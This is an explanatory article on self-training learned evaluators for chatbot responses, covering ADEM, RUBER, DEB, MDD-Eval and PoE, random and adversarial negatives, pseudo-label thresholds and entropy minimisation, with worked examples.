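# Self-training of learned evaluators for chatbot responses

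## What a learned evaluator does and why human labels are scarce

A learned evaluator is a model that scores or ranks a chatbot's responses, ideally as a human rater would. Developers use evaluators to compare chatbots, filter training data and supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The model takes in a context (the preceding turns of a conversation) and a response, and outputs a score, a class or a choice between two responses. To build an evaluator, developers usually need examples with human labels, which are judgements made by people and are slow and expensive to collect. Some developers therefore use self-training, in which they train a model on a small set of human labels, have it label a much larger set of responses, and train on those machine-made labels as well.

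The main evaluators of 2026 are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model learns from human preferences between responses and usually returns a single number, though *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind that writes a critique or a list of criteria before it picks the better response. An LLM judge is a large language model that gives its verdict in text. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that such verdicts now underpin model comparison, reinforcement learning and the curation of synthetic data. Small trained metrics are still used, largely because they need little compute. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a small text classifier that matches or beats off-the-shelf language models up to 70 times its size at checking answers against a reference. In *PoQ-Judge* (2026), the fastest of three small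 judges needed less than a millisecond per response, but its scores correlated at 0.47 with the true quality scores, compared with 0.75 for the most accurate judge.

### The rating task

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, give a conversation about push-ups. One speaker asks whether the other can do them. The other calls it a piece of cake and boasts of 30 a minute, which the first speaker thinks impossible. The boaster has the next turn. Here are three candidate responses:

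- **Relevant:** "Start your timer, here we go."
- **Superficially related but wrong:** "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" This repeats words from the context and stays near the subject of exercise, but it makes no sense as an answer. Researchers call such a response adversarial.
- **Random:** a line from some unrelated conversation, such as a remark about train times.

A person can judge a response at a glance. To record that judgement, researchers typically show several raters the context and the response, ask each for a whole number from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) collected 3,600 ratings of a single quality, appropriateness, by having four crowd workers rate each of 900 responses to 100 everyday conversations.

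Each new version of a chatbot requires paying for new human ratings, because the old ratings apply to the old version's responses. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call expert assessment the gold standard for comprehensiveness but note that it is costly, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. A common compromise, described in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), is to run automated evaluators continuously and have people audit samples.

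### Spearman correlation

Researchers judge a dialogue evaluator by how well its scores agree with human ratings, and the usual measure is Spearman correlation. It compares rankings and ignores the scores themselves, so an evaluator that outputs values from 0 to 1 can stand beside people who rate from 1 to 5. Suppose four people and an evaluator have scored five responses (the numbers are invented):

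| Response | Mean human rating | Human rank | Evaluator's score | Evaluator's rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.00 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3.25 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 | 1 |
| D (adversarial) | 1.75 | 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 9 |
| E (random) | 1.00 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

With no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here Σd² is 12 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. A perfect match of rankings gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. (Tied items share the average of their ranks, and the calculation is then an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.) The evaluator in the example made one mistake. It put the other four responses in exactly the human order, but it fell for the adversarial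 one, and that alone took the correlation from 1 to 0.4.

The same statistic measures how much human raters agree with one another, which varies widely. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021) lists an agreement of 0.376 on the coherence of replies in one set of empathetic conversations and 0.836 on relevance in a set of film dialogues. When agreement is low, a single rating is a noisy label, and the remedy is to pay for more ratings of each response. The paper also lists a Twitter dataset with ten raters for each of its 40,000 responses, or 400,000 ratings in total.

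### Why not compare with a reference answer?

Machine translation researchers had a cheap alternative to human rating called BLEU, a metric that counts the words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. Chatbot researchers adopted it, using a recorded human reply as the reference.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) shows why this goes wrong with an example. One friend suggests seeing a movie, and the recorded reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot that instead welcomes the idea and mentions a new film about Turing has given a good answer, but its BLEU score is 0. A message in a conversation has far more reasonable replies than a sentence has reasonable translations. In the paper's comparison with human ratings, BLEU-2, which counts matching single words and word pairs, had a Spearman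 correlation of 0.36 on Twitter conversations and 0.04 on technical support chat.

Even the 0.36 came mostly from formatting. BLEU-2 had been matching the speaker tags at the start of each utterance, and when Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) removed the tags from the same data in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, the figure fell to 0.065. In a new dataset they collected, people rated 237 responses 4 or 5. After the researchers converted the metrics' scores to the human scale, 147 of those responses scored 2 or lower on both BLEU-2 and ROUGE, a similar overlap metric.

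More references help somewhat. When Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues had annotators write up to five good replies per context, BLEU-2's accuracy at separating relevant responses from random ones rose from 58% to about 68% (chance is 50%). But people have to write those references, and a deployed chatbot encounters contexts that have none.

### ADEM and RUBER

Lowe and colleagues proposed to learn the ratings directly. Their evaluator of 2017, ADEM, used 4,104 rated responses to Twitter conversations, of which 2,872 served for training. A neural network turns the context, the reference and the response into vectors **c**, **r** and **r̂**, and the score is

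score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β.

ADEM learns the matrices M and N from the human ratings by reducing the squared difference between its score and the rater's. The constants α and β put the scores roughly between 1 and 5. On held-out responses, ADEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.428 with human ratings, compared with 0.051 for BLEU-2.

That was a large step, but the result was fragile. When Lowe and colleagues left one source of responses out of the training data and tested ADEM only on that source, the correlation averaged 0.145. This matters because an evaluator is meant to judge chatbots that did not exist when it was trained. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) then found that a change as simple as reversing the order of the words could make it score responses wrongly.

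RUBER took another route, and did without ratings altogether. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, started from about 1.45 million exchanges on a Chinese web forum. For each message q they took the real reply r and drew another reply r⁻ at random from the rest of the data. A network then learned to score the real one higher by at least a margin Δ, by minimising

max{0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻)}.

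The loss is zero once the real reply's score leads by the margin. RUBER combines this score with a measure of the response's similarity to a reference. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.49 on one chatbot and 0.45 on another, close to the average correlation between pairs of raters (0.50 and 0.47). This was a weak test, because the raters used a coarse scale from 0 to 2 and did not agree very well. Still, the result made training data that needs no human annotation look like a serious substitute for human labels.

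### The trouble with random negatives

A randomly drawn reply that stands in for a bad one is a random negative, and it has two faults.

A random negative is usually too easy to reject. A remark about train times shares nothing with a conversation about push-ups, so a network can reject it by checking for a common topic, without learning what makes a reply fit. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues measured this effect with an evaluator called DEB. They trained it first on 727 million Reddit exchanges, then on relevant responses and random negatives from their own dataset. DEB separated relevant responses from random ones with 88% accuracy. When the negatives were adversarial responses instead, its accuracy was 67%, and most of its errors were adversarial responses that it accepted.

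A random negative can also be a good reply, and a model trained on such examples learns to mark down good answers. The same researchers had annotators check 500 random negatives, and the annotators confirmed 95% as irrelevant. The labels of the other 5% are doubtful, even though the researchers had avoided short, generic responses that fit almost any context.

The obvious remedy is to train on harder negatives. *PONE* (2020) selects them by weight instead of at random, and DEB's accuracy on adversarial responses rose to 93% after training on both random and adversarial negatives. But people wrote those adversarial responses by hand, five for each of 11,429 contexts, and others checked them, so the method requires the human work that random negatives were supposed to avoid. Automatic selection risks mislabeling good responses as negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*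 (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in search engines, which learn from negatives in much the same way. They learn little from random negatives, but searching for harder ones turns up more good answers mislabeled as bad.

### Failure outside the training domain

An evaluator can look good on the kind of conversation it was trained on and be nearly useless on another. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021), in *MDD-Eval*, compared DEB with two other evaluators of the time, GRADE and USR, on two sets of human-rated responses. One set came from everyday chat and the other from conversations in which the speakers exchange knowledge about a topic. The scores are Spearman correlations with human ratings:

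| Evaluator | Dialogue data behind the evaluator | Everyday chat | Knowledge-based chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Reddit, then everyday chat | 0.486 | 0.116 |
| GRADE | Everyday chat | 0.533 | 0.217 |
| USR | Knowledge-based chat | 0.367 | 0.423 |

The two sets differ in more than subject. For instance, the knowledge-based contexts are about five times as long. USR did better on them, which is evidence that they are not simply harder to judge, although its gap is much smaller than the other two. The difference is starker for RUBER, which Zhao and colleagues trained on conversations between people with assigned personas. It scored 0.57 on those conversations and 0.06 on everyday chat.

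In a 2021 competition, Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues gave nine teams 14 public datasets for development and held back five for testing. Scores generally fell on the hidden datasets, and the team with the best average on the public ones dropped from 0.52 to 0.02.

The direct solution would be to collect human ratings from every domain, but this is expensive. Unrated conversations are plentiful in every domain.

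### Self-training in outline

ADEM's matrices came from supervised learning, which means training on labels that people have given. RUBER is self-supervised: the labels come from the data itself, because the real reply counts as good and the random one as bad without anybody's opinion. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, and self-training is one form of it. In outline it has four steps:

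1. Train a first evaluator, the teacher, on the human labels available.
2. Have the teacher label a large set of unrated responses. These labels are pseudo-labels.
3. Discard the examples on which the teacher's predicted probability falls below a chosen confidence threshold.
4. Train a second evaluator, the student, on what remains. The student may then become the teacher for another round.

Self-training uses cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, to fit the student to its labels. Cross-entropy measures how badly predicted probabilities q fit a label p. When the label names a single class, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that class. Some versions add KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), to keep the student's predictions steady when the wording of a response changes slightly. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

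Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues built MDD-Eval on this plan, with a teacher trained on everyday chat and a student trained on four kinds of conversation. No human judges the new conversations at any step, so the student learns what counts as a good reply from a teacher working outside its own training domain. How well this works depends first on the teacher.

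## Training the first evaluator on a small set of human labels

Developers usually make the first evaluator by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. If the labels are ratings from 1 to 5, the model can learn to predict the number (regression). If the labels are classes such as "relevant" and "random", it can learn to predict a probability for each class (classification).

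### Regression: predicting the rating

The evaluator that Zhao and colleagues built in 2020 is a regression model. Its main part is RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that learned to represent text by predicting hidden words. Scoring takes three steps:

1. RoBERTa takes the context and the response as one text and turns them into a vector **d**.
2. A small neural network turns **d** into a single number z.
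3. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1, and a rescaling puts the result on the raters' scale:

score = 4σ(z) + 1.

A z of 0 gives a rating of 3, and a z of 3 gives about 4.8. Training adjusts both RoBERTa and the small network.

Unlike ADEM, this evaluator gets no reference answer. Zhao and colleagues left it out after an experiment with RUBER. Of the 90 responses in their test set, 13 were the recorded human replies, which are identical to the reference. The reference had mostly helped RUBER to identify these replies. Without them, the Spearman correlation of RUBER's reference comparison fell from 0.29 to 0.13, while that of its context comparison rose from 0.29 to 0.39.

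### What 720 rated responses added

The researchers took 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection written by people. For each one, they gathered the recorded reply, a random reply and 18 replies from six chatbot models. They chose 900 of these 2,000 responses for rating.

The crowd workers did not agree well. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.431, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The researchers removed 895 of the 3,600 ratings as outliers, and alpha rose to 0.815, but removing dissenting ratings raises agreement almost automatically. The evaluator learned the majority's view of each response and was also tested against it.

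Of the 900 responses, 720 served for training, 90 for validation and 90 for testing. Before the evaluator saw any ratings, it learned RUBER's task of telling real replies from random ones, on about 130,000 examples. These are the results on the test set:

| Evaluator | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| RUBER, no human ratings | 0.31 |
| RUBER, fine-tuned on the 720 responses | 0.41 |
| The same, without the reference comparison | 0.39 |
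| RoBERTa evaluator | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning on human ratings improved RUBER by 0.10. Replacing its older recurrent network with RoBERTa added a further 0.27, so the better encoder mattered more than the labels. RoBERTa still needs training for the task. In *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Language Models on Dialog Evaluation*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) scored responses to the same conversations by comparing RoBERTa's vectors directly, without fine-tuning, and their scores' correlation with human ratings averaged 0.08.

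The test set has only 90 responses, so these figures are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.52 to 0.77. The interval around 0.41 runs from 0.22 to 0.57 and easily includes 0.31, so RUBER's gain from the ratings could be partly luck. The researchers also appear to have divided the data by response and not by conversation, so the test responses probably share conversations with the training data. The 13 recorded replies in the test set must come from 13 different conversations, but at nine rated responses per conversation, 90 responses would fill only ten.

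Their transfer experiment is a better check in this respect. They collected ratings for another 900 responses, this time to conversations from PersonaChat, in which the speakers have assigned personas.

| Trained on | Tested on DailyDialog | Tested on PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| PersonaChat | 0.47 | 0.76 |

PersonaChat ratings seem easier to predict, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. An evaluator trained on the other collection scores 0.07 lower on PersonaChat and 0.19 lower on DailyDialog. RUBER scored only 0.17 when trained on DailyDialog and tested on PersonaChat. However, the same kinds of chatbot produced the responses in both collections, so the experiment provides little evidence about responses from a new kind of chatbot, which is where ADEM had failed.

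### Classification: predicting the kind of response

The teacher in *MDD-Eval* also starts from RoBERTa-large and takes the context and response as one text, but it has three outputs, one each for the classes relevant, adversarial and random. The model converts these into probabilities that sum to 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy between them and the human label.

Suppose the untrained teacher gives the response about eating a piece of cake before gym invented probabilities of 0.70 for relevant, 0.25 for adversarial and 0.05 for random. The correct class is adversarial, so the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the correct class. At 0.90, the loss is about 0.11.

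To score a response, the teacher uses the probability of "relevant" and ignores how the rest divides between the other two classes:

score = P(relevant | context, response).

The cake response would score 0.70 before training and at most 0.10 afterwards.

This number measures the model's confidence that a response belongs to the relevant class. It measures quality less directly than a predicted rating does, because the labels do not distinguish adequate replies from excellent ones. A middling score indicates low confidence, whether or not the reply itself is middling. The probabilities are useful for self-training because they can be compared with a confidence threshold, whereas a predicted rating of 3.2 does not include a measure of certainty.

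### Why written adversarial replies teach more

The teacher's labels come from DailyDialog++, the dataset Sai and colleagues used to train DEB. It has contexts with five relevant replies and five adversarial ones, all written by people, plus five random ones. About 7,600 other contexts have only relevant replies. Annotators wrote each adversarial reply by picking words from the context and using them or related words, such as synonyms and antonyms, in a reply that made no sense there. Two other annotators removed or rewrote any reply that was borderline acceptable, and one more person made a final check.

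Adversarial replies are worth the effort because the model cannot reject them by topic, so they keep producing large losses for longer than random replies do. Once the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the correct class for a random reply, the loss is 0.01 and the example hardly changes the model.

Sai and colleagues found the same difference in DEB's internal vectors. They measured how closely a set of vectors clusters by averaging the vectors' cosine similarity to their mean. This average is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. After DEB's general training on Reddit, relevant and random replies together scored 0.59, and relevant and adversarial replies together scored 0.74, so the adversarial replies lay closer to the relevant ones than the random replies did. After fine-tuning on DailyDialog++, the scores fell to 0.37 and 0.35, so DEB had learned to separate both random and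 adversarial replies from relevant ones.

Adversarial replies do not make random ones superfluous, however. The researchers trained several evaluators on relevant replies plus different kinds of bad ones, and tested how accurately each separated relevant replies from random and from adversarial ones (RUBER-Large is a bigger version of RUBER):

| Evaluator | Bad replies in training | Accuracy against random | Accuracy against adversarial |
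|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82% | 69% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 64% | 90% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 80% | 87% |
| DEB | Random | 88% | 67% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86% | 82% |
| DEB | Both | 89% | 93% |

Training on adversarial replies alone made RUBER-Large much worse at rejecting random ones, so it apparently learned something peculiar to the adversarial replies, possibly their length. They average 13.8 words and the relevant replies 10.1, so a model can reduce its loss slightly by giving long replies lower scores. ADEM, whose training adjusts only two matrices, hardly benefited from adversarial replies. IIT Madras' *DailyDialog++* (2020), the dataset's web page, lists ADEM's accuracy against adversarial replies as 64% after training on random replies and 67% after training on both kinds.

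Training an evaluator on even a few adversarial replies helps it catch many more of them. When Sai and colleagues added just 500 adversarial replies, covering 100 contexts, to the random replies used to train DEB, the share of adversarial replies it caught rose from 46% to 71%.

### Regression or classification?

Human ratings have an order, which ordinary classification ignores. If the correct rating is 5, cross-entropy over five classes depends only on the probability given to 5, so the loss is the same whether the rest goes to 4 or to 1. Regression penalises the larger error more, but it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and raters may not use the scale that way.

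*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) compares regression and classification in reward models that grade single steps of a mathematical solution. Regression did better on every benchmark when the training labels had three levels, and the results were nearly identical when they had two. However, in the three-level comparison, the classifier's training data merged the neutral label into the positive one, which may explain part of regression's lead.

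Ordinal regression is a compromise. The model produces one score s and also learns cut-points τ between neighbouring levels, so that in the usual form

P(rating ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − s).

Ordinal regression keeps the order of the rating levels without assuming that they are equally far apart. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models, using human preferences on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". For LLM judges, *REAL* (2026) proposes a regression-aware form of reinforcement learning.

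The available labels often determine what a first evaluator is trained to predict. DailyDialog++ has class labels because its annotators wrote each reply to fit a requested class, so the class was known before anyone judged the reply.

### How many labels are enough?

A "small" set of human labels can be 720 rated responses or the roughly 139,000 labelled pairs used to train the *MDD-Eval* teacher. These counts are hard to compare because the examples take different amounts of human work. A rated response requires several people's opinions, an adversarial reply requires a writer and three checkers, and a random reply requires no human work.

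Even the lower figure may be more than is needed. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator performed nearly as well with about 100 rated responses as with the full set. They had already trained it on 130,000 unrated examples, so the ratings mainly had to adjust what it had learned about which replies fit.

More recent results are less encouraging for this method. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a newer model of RoBERTa's type, to predict human ratings on five tasks. They report Kendall correlation, which compares how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order and how many in the opposite order. On the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the fine-tuned model scored 0.04, while Qwen3-32B, a general language model given only the annotators' instructions, scored 0.33.

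Several things could explain the gap between the 2020 and 2025 results. ModernBERT had no preliminary training on real and random replies, and it made three passes through the ratings, while Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 50. The older test was probably also easier, because telling human replies from random ones and the output of weak chatbots takes less judgement than ranking a modern assistant's answers.

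Small trained evaluators can still beat large judges on some tasks. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, compared prompted judges with evaluators built on Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Evaluator | Safety of assistant conversations | Accuracy of summaries |
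|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.638 | 0.464 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.642 | 0.439 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to output a rating directly | 0.672 | 0.246 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to explain and then rate | 0.709 | 0.480 |

The direct version is the closest to the 2020 design, and it came out ahead of both judges on one task and far behind on the other. Adding explanations, which a second Gemma module first learned from GPT-OSS-120B, helped on both. (On summaries, the lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is within the margin of error.)

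With very few labels, it can be better to leave a large judge unchanged and use the labels to correct its scores. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a judge is difficult when labels are scarce, and instead fits a small ordinal model to the judge's output. The corrected judgements were better than the raw ones on every dataset and measure. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) likewise learns a lightweight mapping from a judge's scores to human ones. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan and colleagues had a language model write evaluation criteria and used human ratings to select and weight them. Like the other two methods, this one needs few labels because it has few parameters to learn. On the three datasets where they varied the number of rated examples, performance levelled off at about 80 examples.

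### What the labels leave out

An evaluator often learns little beyond the quality that its labels measure. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs only on ratings of appropriateness, though their crowd workers also rated relevance and grammar. Its scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the relevance ratings but only 0.15 with the grammar ratings. The labels account for much of this gap. People's ratings of appropriateness had a correlation of 0.91 with relevance and 0.34 with grammar, since a grammatical reply can easily be irrelevant.

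DEB has a similar weakness. After training on random bad replies, it accepted 88% of good replies. When Sai and colleagues reversed the word order of the good replies, it still accepted 60% of them.

A classifier can learn little about grammar or generic replies from DailyDialog++. The researchers checked that even the adversarial replies were grammatical. Relevant, adversarial and random replies are all mostly well-formed sentences, so a classifier can hardly use grammar to tell them apart. Short generic replies are also rare, because the researchers told annotators to avoid answers like "Okay" and "Sure" and avoided short responses when drawing the random ones.

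This data therefore gives the teacher very few examples of broken sentences or stock phrases, both of which chatbots produce. The teacher still assigns such responses a class, and the student then trains on that class as if it were a human label.

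## Producing unlabelled responses and giving them pseudo-labels

Recorded conversations are easy to find, but almost all the replies in them are good. A student model must also train on bad replies, including subtly bad ones. For *MDD-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues therefore produced most of their unlabelled responses by altering, generating and swapping replies, and then had the teacher model label them. They called the resulting dataset MDD-Data.

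### How they built MDD-Data

The researchers started from four collections of conversations between people: DailyDialog (everyday chat), ConvAI2 (speakers with assigned personas), EmpatheticDialogues (one speaker describes an emotional experience and the other responds) and TopicalChat (speakers exchange knowledge about a topic). They left out the test sets because some evaluation benchmarks draw their contexts from these sets. Each context is one to four consecutive utterances, and the next utterance is the original reply.

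They then made new replies in several ways. In this table, every reply but the first is an invented example:

| Method | Example | Intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reply | Start your timer, here we go. | Relevant |
| Back-translation: translate into German and back | Set your timer, off we go. | Relevant |
| Have a chatbot answer the context | I do it every morning, watch me. | Relevant |
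| Drop words | Start your, here we. | Adversarial |
| Shuffle words | Timer go your here start we. | Adversarial |
| Repeat words | Start start your timer timer, here we go. | Adversarial |
| Mask-and-fill | Start your oven, here we go. | Adversarial |
| Take a random reply from elsewhere | The last train leaves at six. | Random |

DialoGPT and BlenderBot, two strong dialogue models of the time, generated some of the replies, which can bring the models' patterns into the training data. Random replies came from other conversations or from the pools of generated and back-translated replies. Dropping, shuffling and repeating words imitates the broken output of weak chatbots.

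Mask-and-fill generates adversarial replies automatically, as a substitute for the ones people wrote for DailyDialog++. It blanks out one or a few neighbouring words in a good reply, and a language model trained to fill gaps replaces them. The new reply keeps most of the original wording but should be subtly wrong.

None of these methods always produces a reply of the intended class. If the model fills the gap with "stopwatch" instead of "oven", the reply is still good. Back-translation can garble a sentence, and a chatbot can miss the point. The teacher therefore gave every pair a probability for each of the three classes, and the researchers discarded pairs whose highest probability was below 70%. They report that this threshold balanced quality and quantity well. They also removed replies that were made to be bad but that the teacher classified as good (false negatives).

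This second check may have removed some of the broken sentences. DEB, trained on the same dataset, often accepted replies with reversed word order. If the teacher accepted shuffled replies as often, many of them failed the check, and the student was trained on fewer than the researchers intended.

Filtering and balancing probably removed most of the generated pairs. The researchers sampled ten new pairs per technique for each original pair. The four collections contain roughly 600,000 original pairs, so applying five techniques to all of them would produce about 30 million candidates. Only 2.6 million pairs remained, and the final student trained on 600,000 of these to save time.

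Balancing makes the three classes equally common in the dataset. Without it, a student trained mostly on random replies could lower its loss by predicting "random" whenever a case is unclear. The simplest method is to cut every class to the size of the smallest. If filtering leaves 1,200 random, 900 relevant and 300 adversarial replies, this keeps 300 of each and discards almost two thirds of the data. However, the classes are counted by pseudo-label, so the true classes can still be unbalanced if some pseudo-labels are wrong.

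### The PoE pipeline

A year later, much the same group built a larger dataset for an evaluator called PoE, which has a separate small module for each kind of conversation. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022), in *PoE*, changed most of the settings:

| | MDD-Data | PoE's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Four collections | The same four and Reddit |
| Labeller | Teacher trained on DailyDialog++ | DEB |
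| Classes | Relevant, adversarial, random | Appropriate, inappropriate |
| Confidence threshold | 70% | 90% |
| Pairs used for training | 600,000 | 2 million (400,000 per collection) |

They chose DEB because its earlier training on Reddit should help it handle conversations other than everyday chat. They also made the bad replies harder to recognise. They now gave the gap-filling model a different conversation, so that the names and details it supplied would not fit the real one. Another method scrambled an utterance from the context, which yields a bad reply that shares nearly all its words with the context.

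The researchers credit part of PoE's success to this quality control. As evidence, they trained simple evaluators, each on one collection, and compared them with older evaluators trained on unfiltered random negatives. The new evaluators had a higher average Spearman correlation on both everyday chat (0.44 vs. 0.41) and knowledge-based chat (0.37 vs. 0.32). But the new data also contained more kinds of reply, so the comparison does not show how much the filter contributed.

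### Hard and soft labels

Suppose the teacher predicts that a reply is relevant with probability 0.75, adversarial with probability 0.20 and random with probability 0.05. The soft label is then (0.75, 0.20, 0.05), while the hard label is (1, 0, 0) because it keeps only the most likely class.

Cross-entropy accepts either a soft or a hard label as its target, but the student learns different predictions from each. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the student also predicts 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling until the student predicts "relevant" with a probability of 1, even though the teacher gave it only 0.75.

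The student in *MDD-Eval* trains on soft labels. *PoE* uses DEB's probabilities to filter the pairs but then trains on labels of 1 or 0. At a threshold of 90%, this rounding makes little difference, since it changes a probability by at most 0.1.

Training on hard labels is closely related to entropy minimisation. The entropy of a prediction,

H(q) = −Σ q log q,

measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 for a certain prediction, about 0.69 for the example above and 1.10 when all three classes are equally likely. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed to train a classifier by maximising

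(log-likelihood of the human labels) − λ × (entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data).

The number λ sets the weight of the unlabelled data. They noted that a form of self-training corresponds to λ = 1 and suggested that smaller values would be safer.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) connected pseudo-labelling to entropy minimisation for neural networks. The method gives each unlabelled example the class with the highest predicted probability, without a confidence threshold, and recalculates these labels at every update of the network. The loss on an unlabelled example is then −ln(max q), where q is the predicted class distribution. This loss differs from the entropy of q, but both reach zero only when the prediction is certain, so training lowers both.

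Lee tested this on handwritten digits, with 600 labelled images. Adding the unlabelled images and their pseudo-labels reduced the average entropy on the unlabelled images from 0.035 to 0.007, and the error rate on test images from 8.6% to 5.0%.

Lower entropy helped there because digits form distinct groups. A network can lower the entropy of its predictions for nearly all of them by moving its boundary into the sparse region between a group of 0s and a group of 1s, which is also where the boundary should be. Overlapping classes have no such gap. In experiments with artificial data, Grandvalet and Bengio found that unlabelled examples helped most when the classes overlapped least.

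Random chatbot replies lie far from good ones, but adversarial replies lie closer, and people often disagree about them. Hard labels on adversarial replies can train a student to be more certain than the human raters are.

### Why a model learns little from its own labels

If a model labels every unlabelled response and then trains on all of those labels by minimising the number of errors, the unlabelled data have no effect on the solution, as *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006) notes. The model already agrees with its own labels, so they add no errors to correct.

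Under cross-entropy, a model gets no update from soft labels that match its own predictions. For each class, the gradient at the model's output is q − p, the prediction minus the label, which is zero when the two are equal. Hard labels give a nonzero gradient, but it mainly makes the model more confident in what it already predicted. It may also move the boundary between classes, which can improve or reduce the model's accuracy.

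The pseudo-labels contain no information that was not already in the model. Grandvalet and Bengio write that an unlabelled example gives no information about its class unless one assumes some relationship between the two. Self-training can still work because practical versions add something to this basic procedure.

Self-training can also include a selection step, which drops pseudo-labels with low confidence. If confident labels are more accurate than doubtful ones, the student then trains on a more accurate set than the teacher's full set of labels. It can also add noise by training the student on an altered copy of a reply with the original's label, so that the student has to rely on features that survive the alteration.

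Unlabelled conversations from a new domain can help a student outperform its teacher in that domain. A teacher trained on everyday chat may correctly judge only the obvious cases in conversations about football. But those cases contain football vocabulary and typical exchanges between fans, so a student trained on them may handle less obvious cases that the teacher gets wrong.

The researchers also know how they made each reply, and this knowledge does not come from the teacher at all. In DailyDialog++, annotators confirmed 95% of a sample of random replies as irrelevant. Suppose a teacher classifies 90% of good and of bad replies correctly, and its errors are unrelated to whether a random reply happens to fit. If it rejects a random reply, the probability that the reply really is bad is

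0.95 × 0.90 / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.994.

Used alone, one source of evidence would leave 5% of the labels wrong and the other 10%. Together they would leave 0.6% wrong among the replies kept, if their errors were independent. The true figure will be higher, because both are likely to mislabel a random reply that shares a topic with the context.

### A worked example

Here are invented probabilities for six replies in the push-up conversation:

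| Reply | Relevant | Adversarial | Random | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start your timer, here we go. | **0.96** | 0.03 | 0.01 | Relevant |
| B. I do it every morning, watch me. | **0.81** | 0.16 | 0.03 | Relevant |
| C. Start your oven, here we go. | **0.76** | 0.21 | 0.03 | Adversarial |
| D. Timer go your here start we. | **0.48** | 0.47 | 0.05 | Adversarial |
| E. The last train leaves at six. | 0.01 | 0.04 | **0.95** | Random |
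| F. I cycle to work twice a week. | 0.06 | **0.52** | 0.42 | Random |

Without a threshold, all six pairs go into training, and three of the labels are right (A, B and E). A threshold of 70% removes D and F, so coverage falls to four replies out of six and accuracy rises to three out of four. At 90%, only A and E remain. Both labels are right, but coverage falls to two out of six, and these two replies are so easy that the student has little to learn from them.

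The same trade-off occurs in real data. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) plots it for an image dataset and concludes that no fixed threshold gives both high accuracy and high coverage.

Reply C is the harmful mistake at the 70% threshold. The teacher labels it relevant with fairly high confidence, so the student would learn that starting an oven is a sensible thing to say. The check for false negatives removes it because it came from mask-and-fill and should therefore be bad. Combined with the 70% threshold, this check keeps A, B and E, all with correct labels. That is one more reply than the 90% threshold keeps, and B is less obvious than the other two.

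The number of classes also changes what a threshold means. Reply F fails both thresholds because the teacher splits 0.94 of the probability between adversarial and random. A labeller with DEB's two classes could label F inappropriate with 94% confidence and keep it. PoE's 90% threshold is therefore not simply a stricter version of *MDD-Eval*'s 70%.

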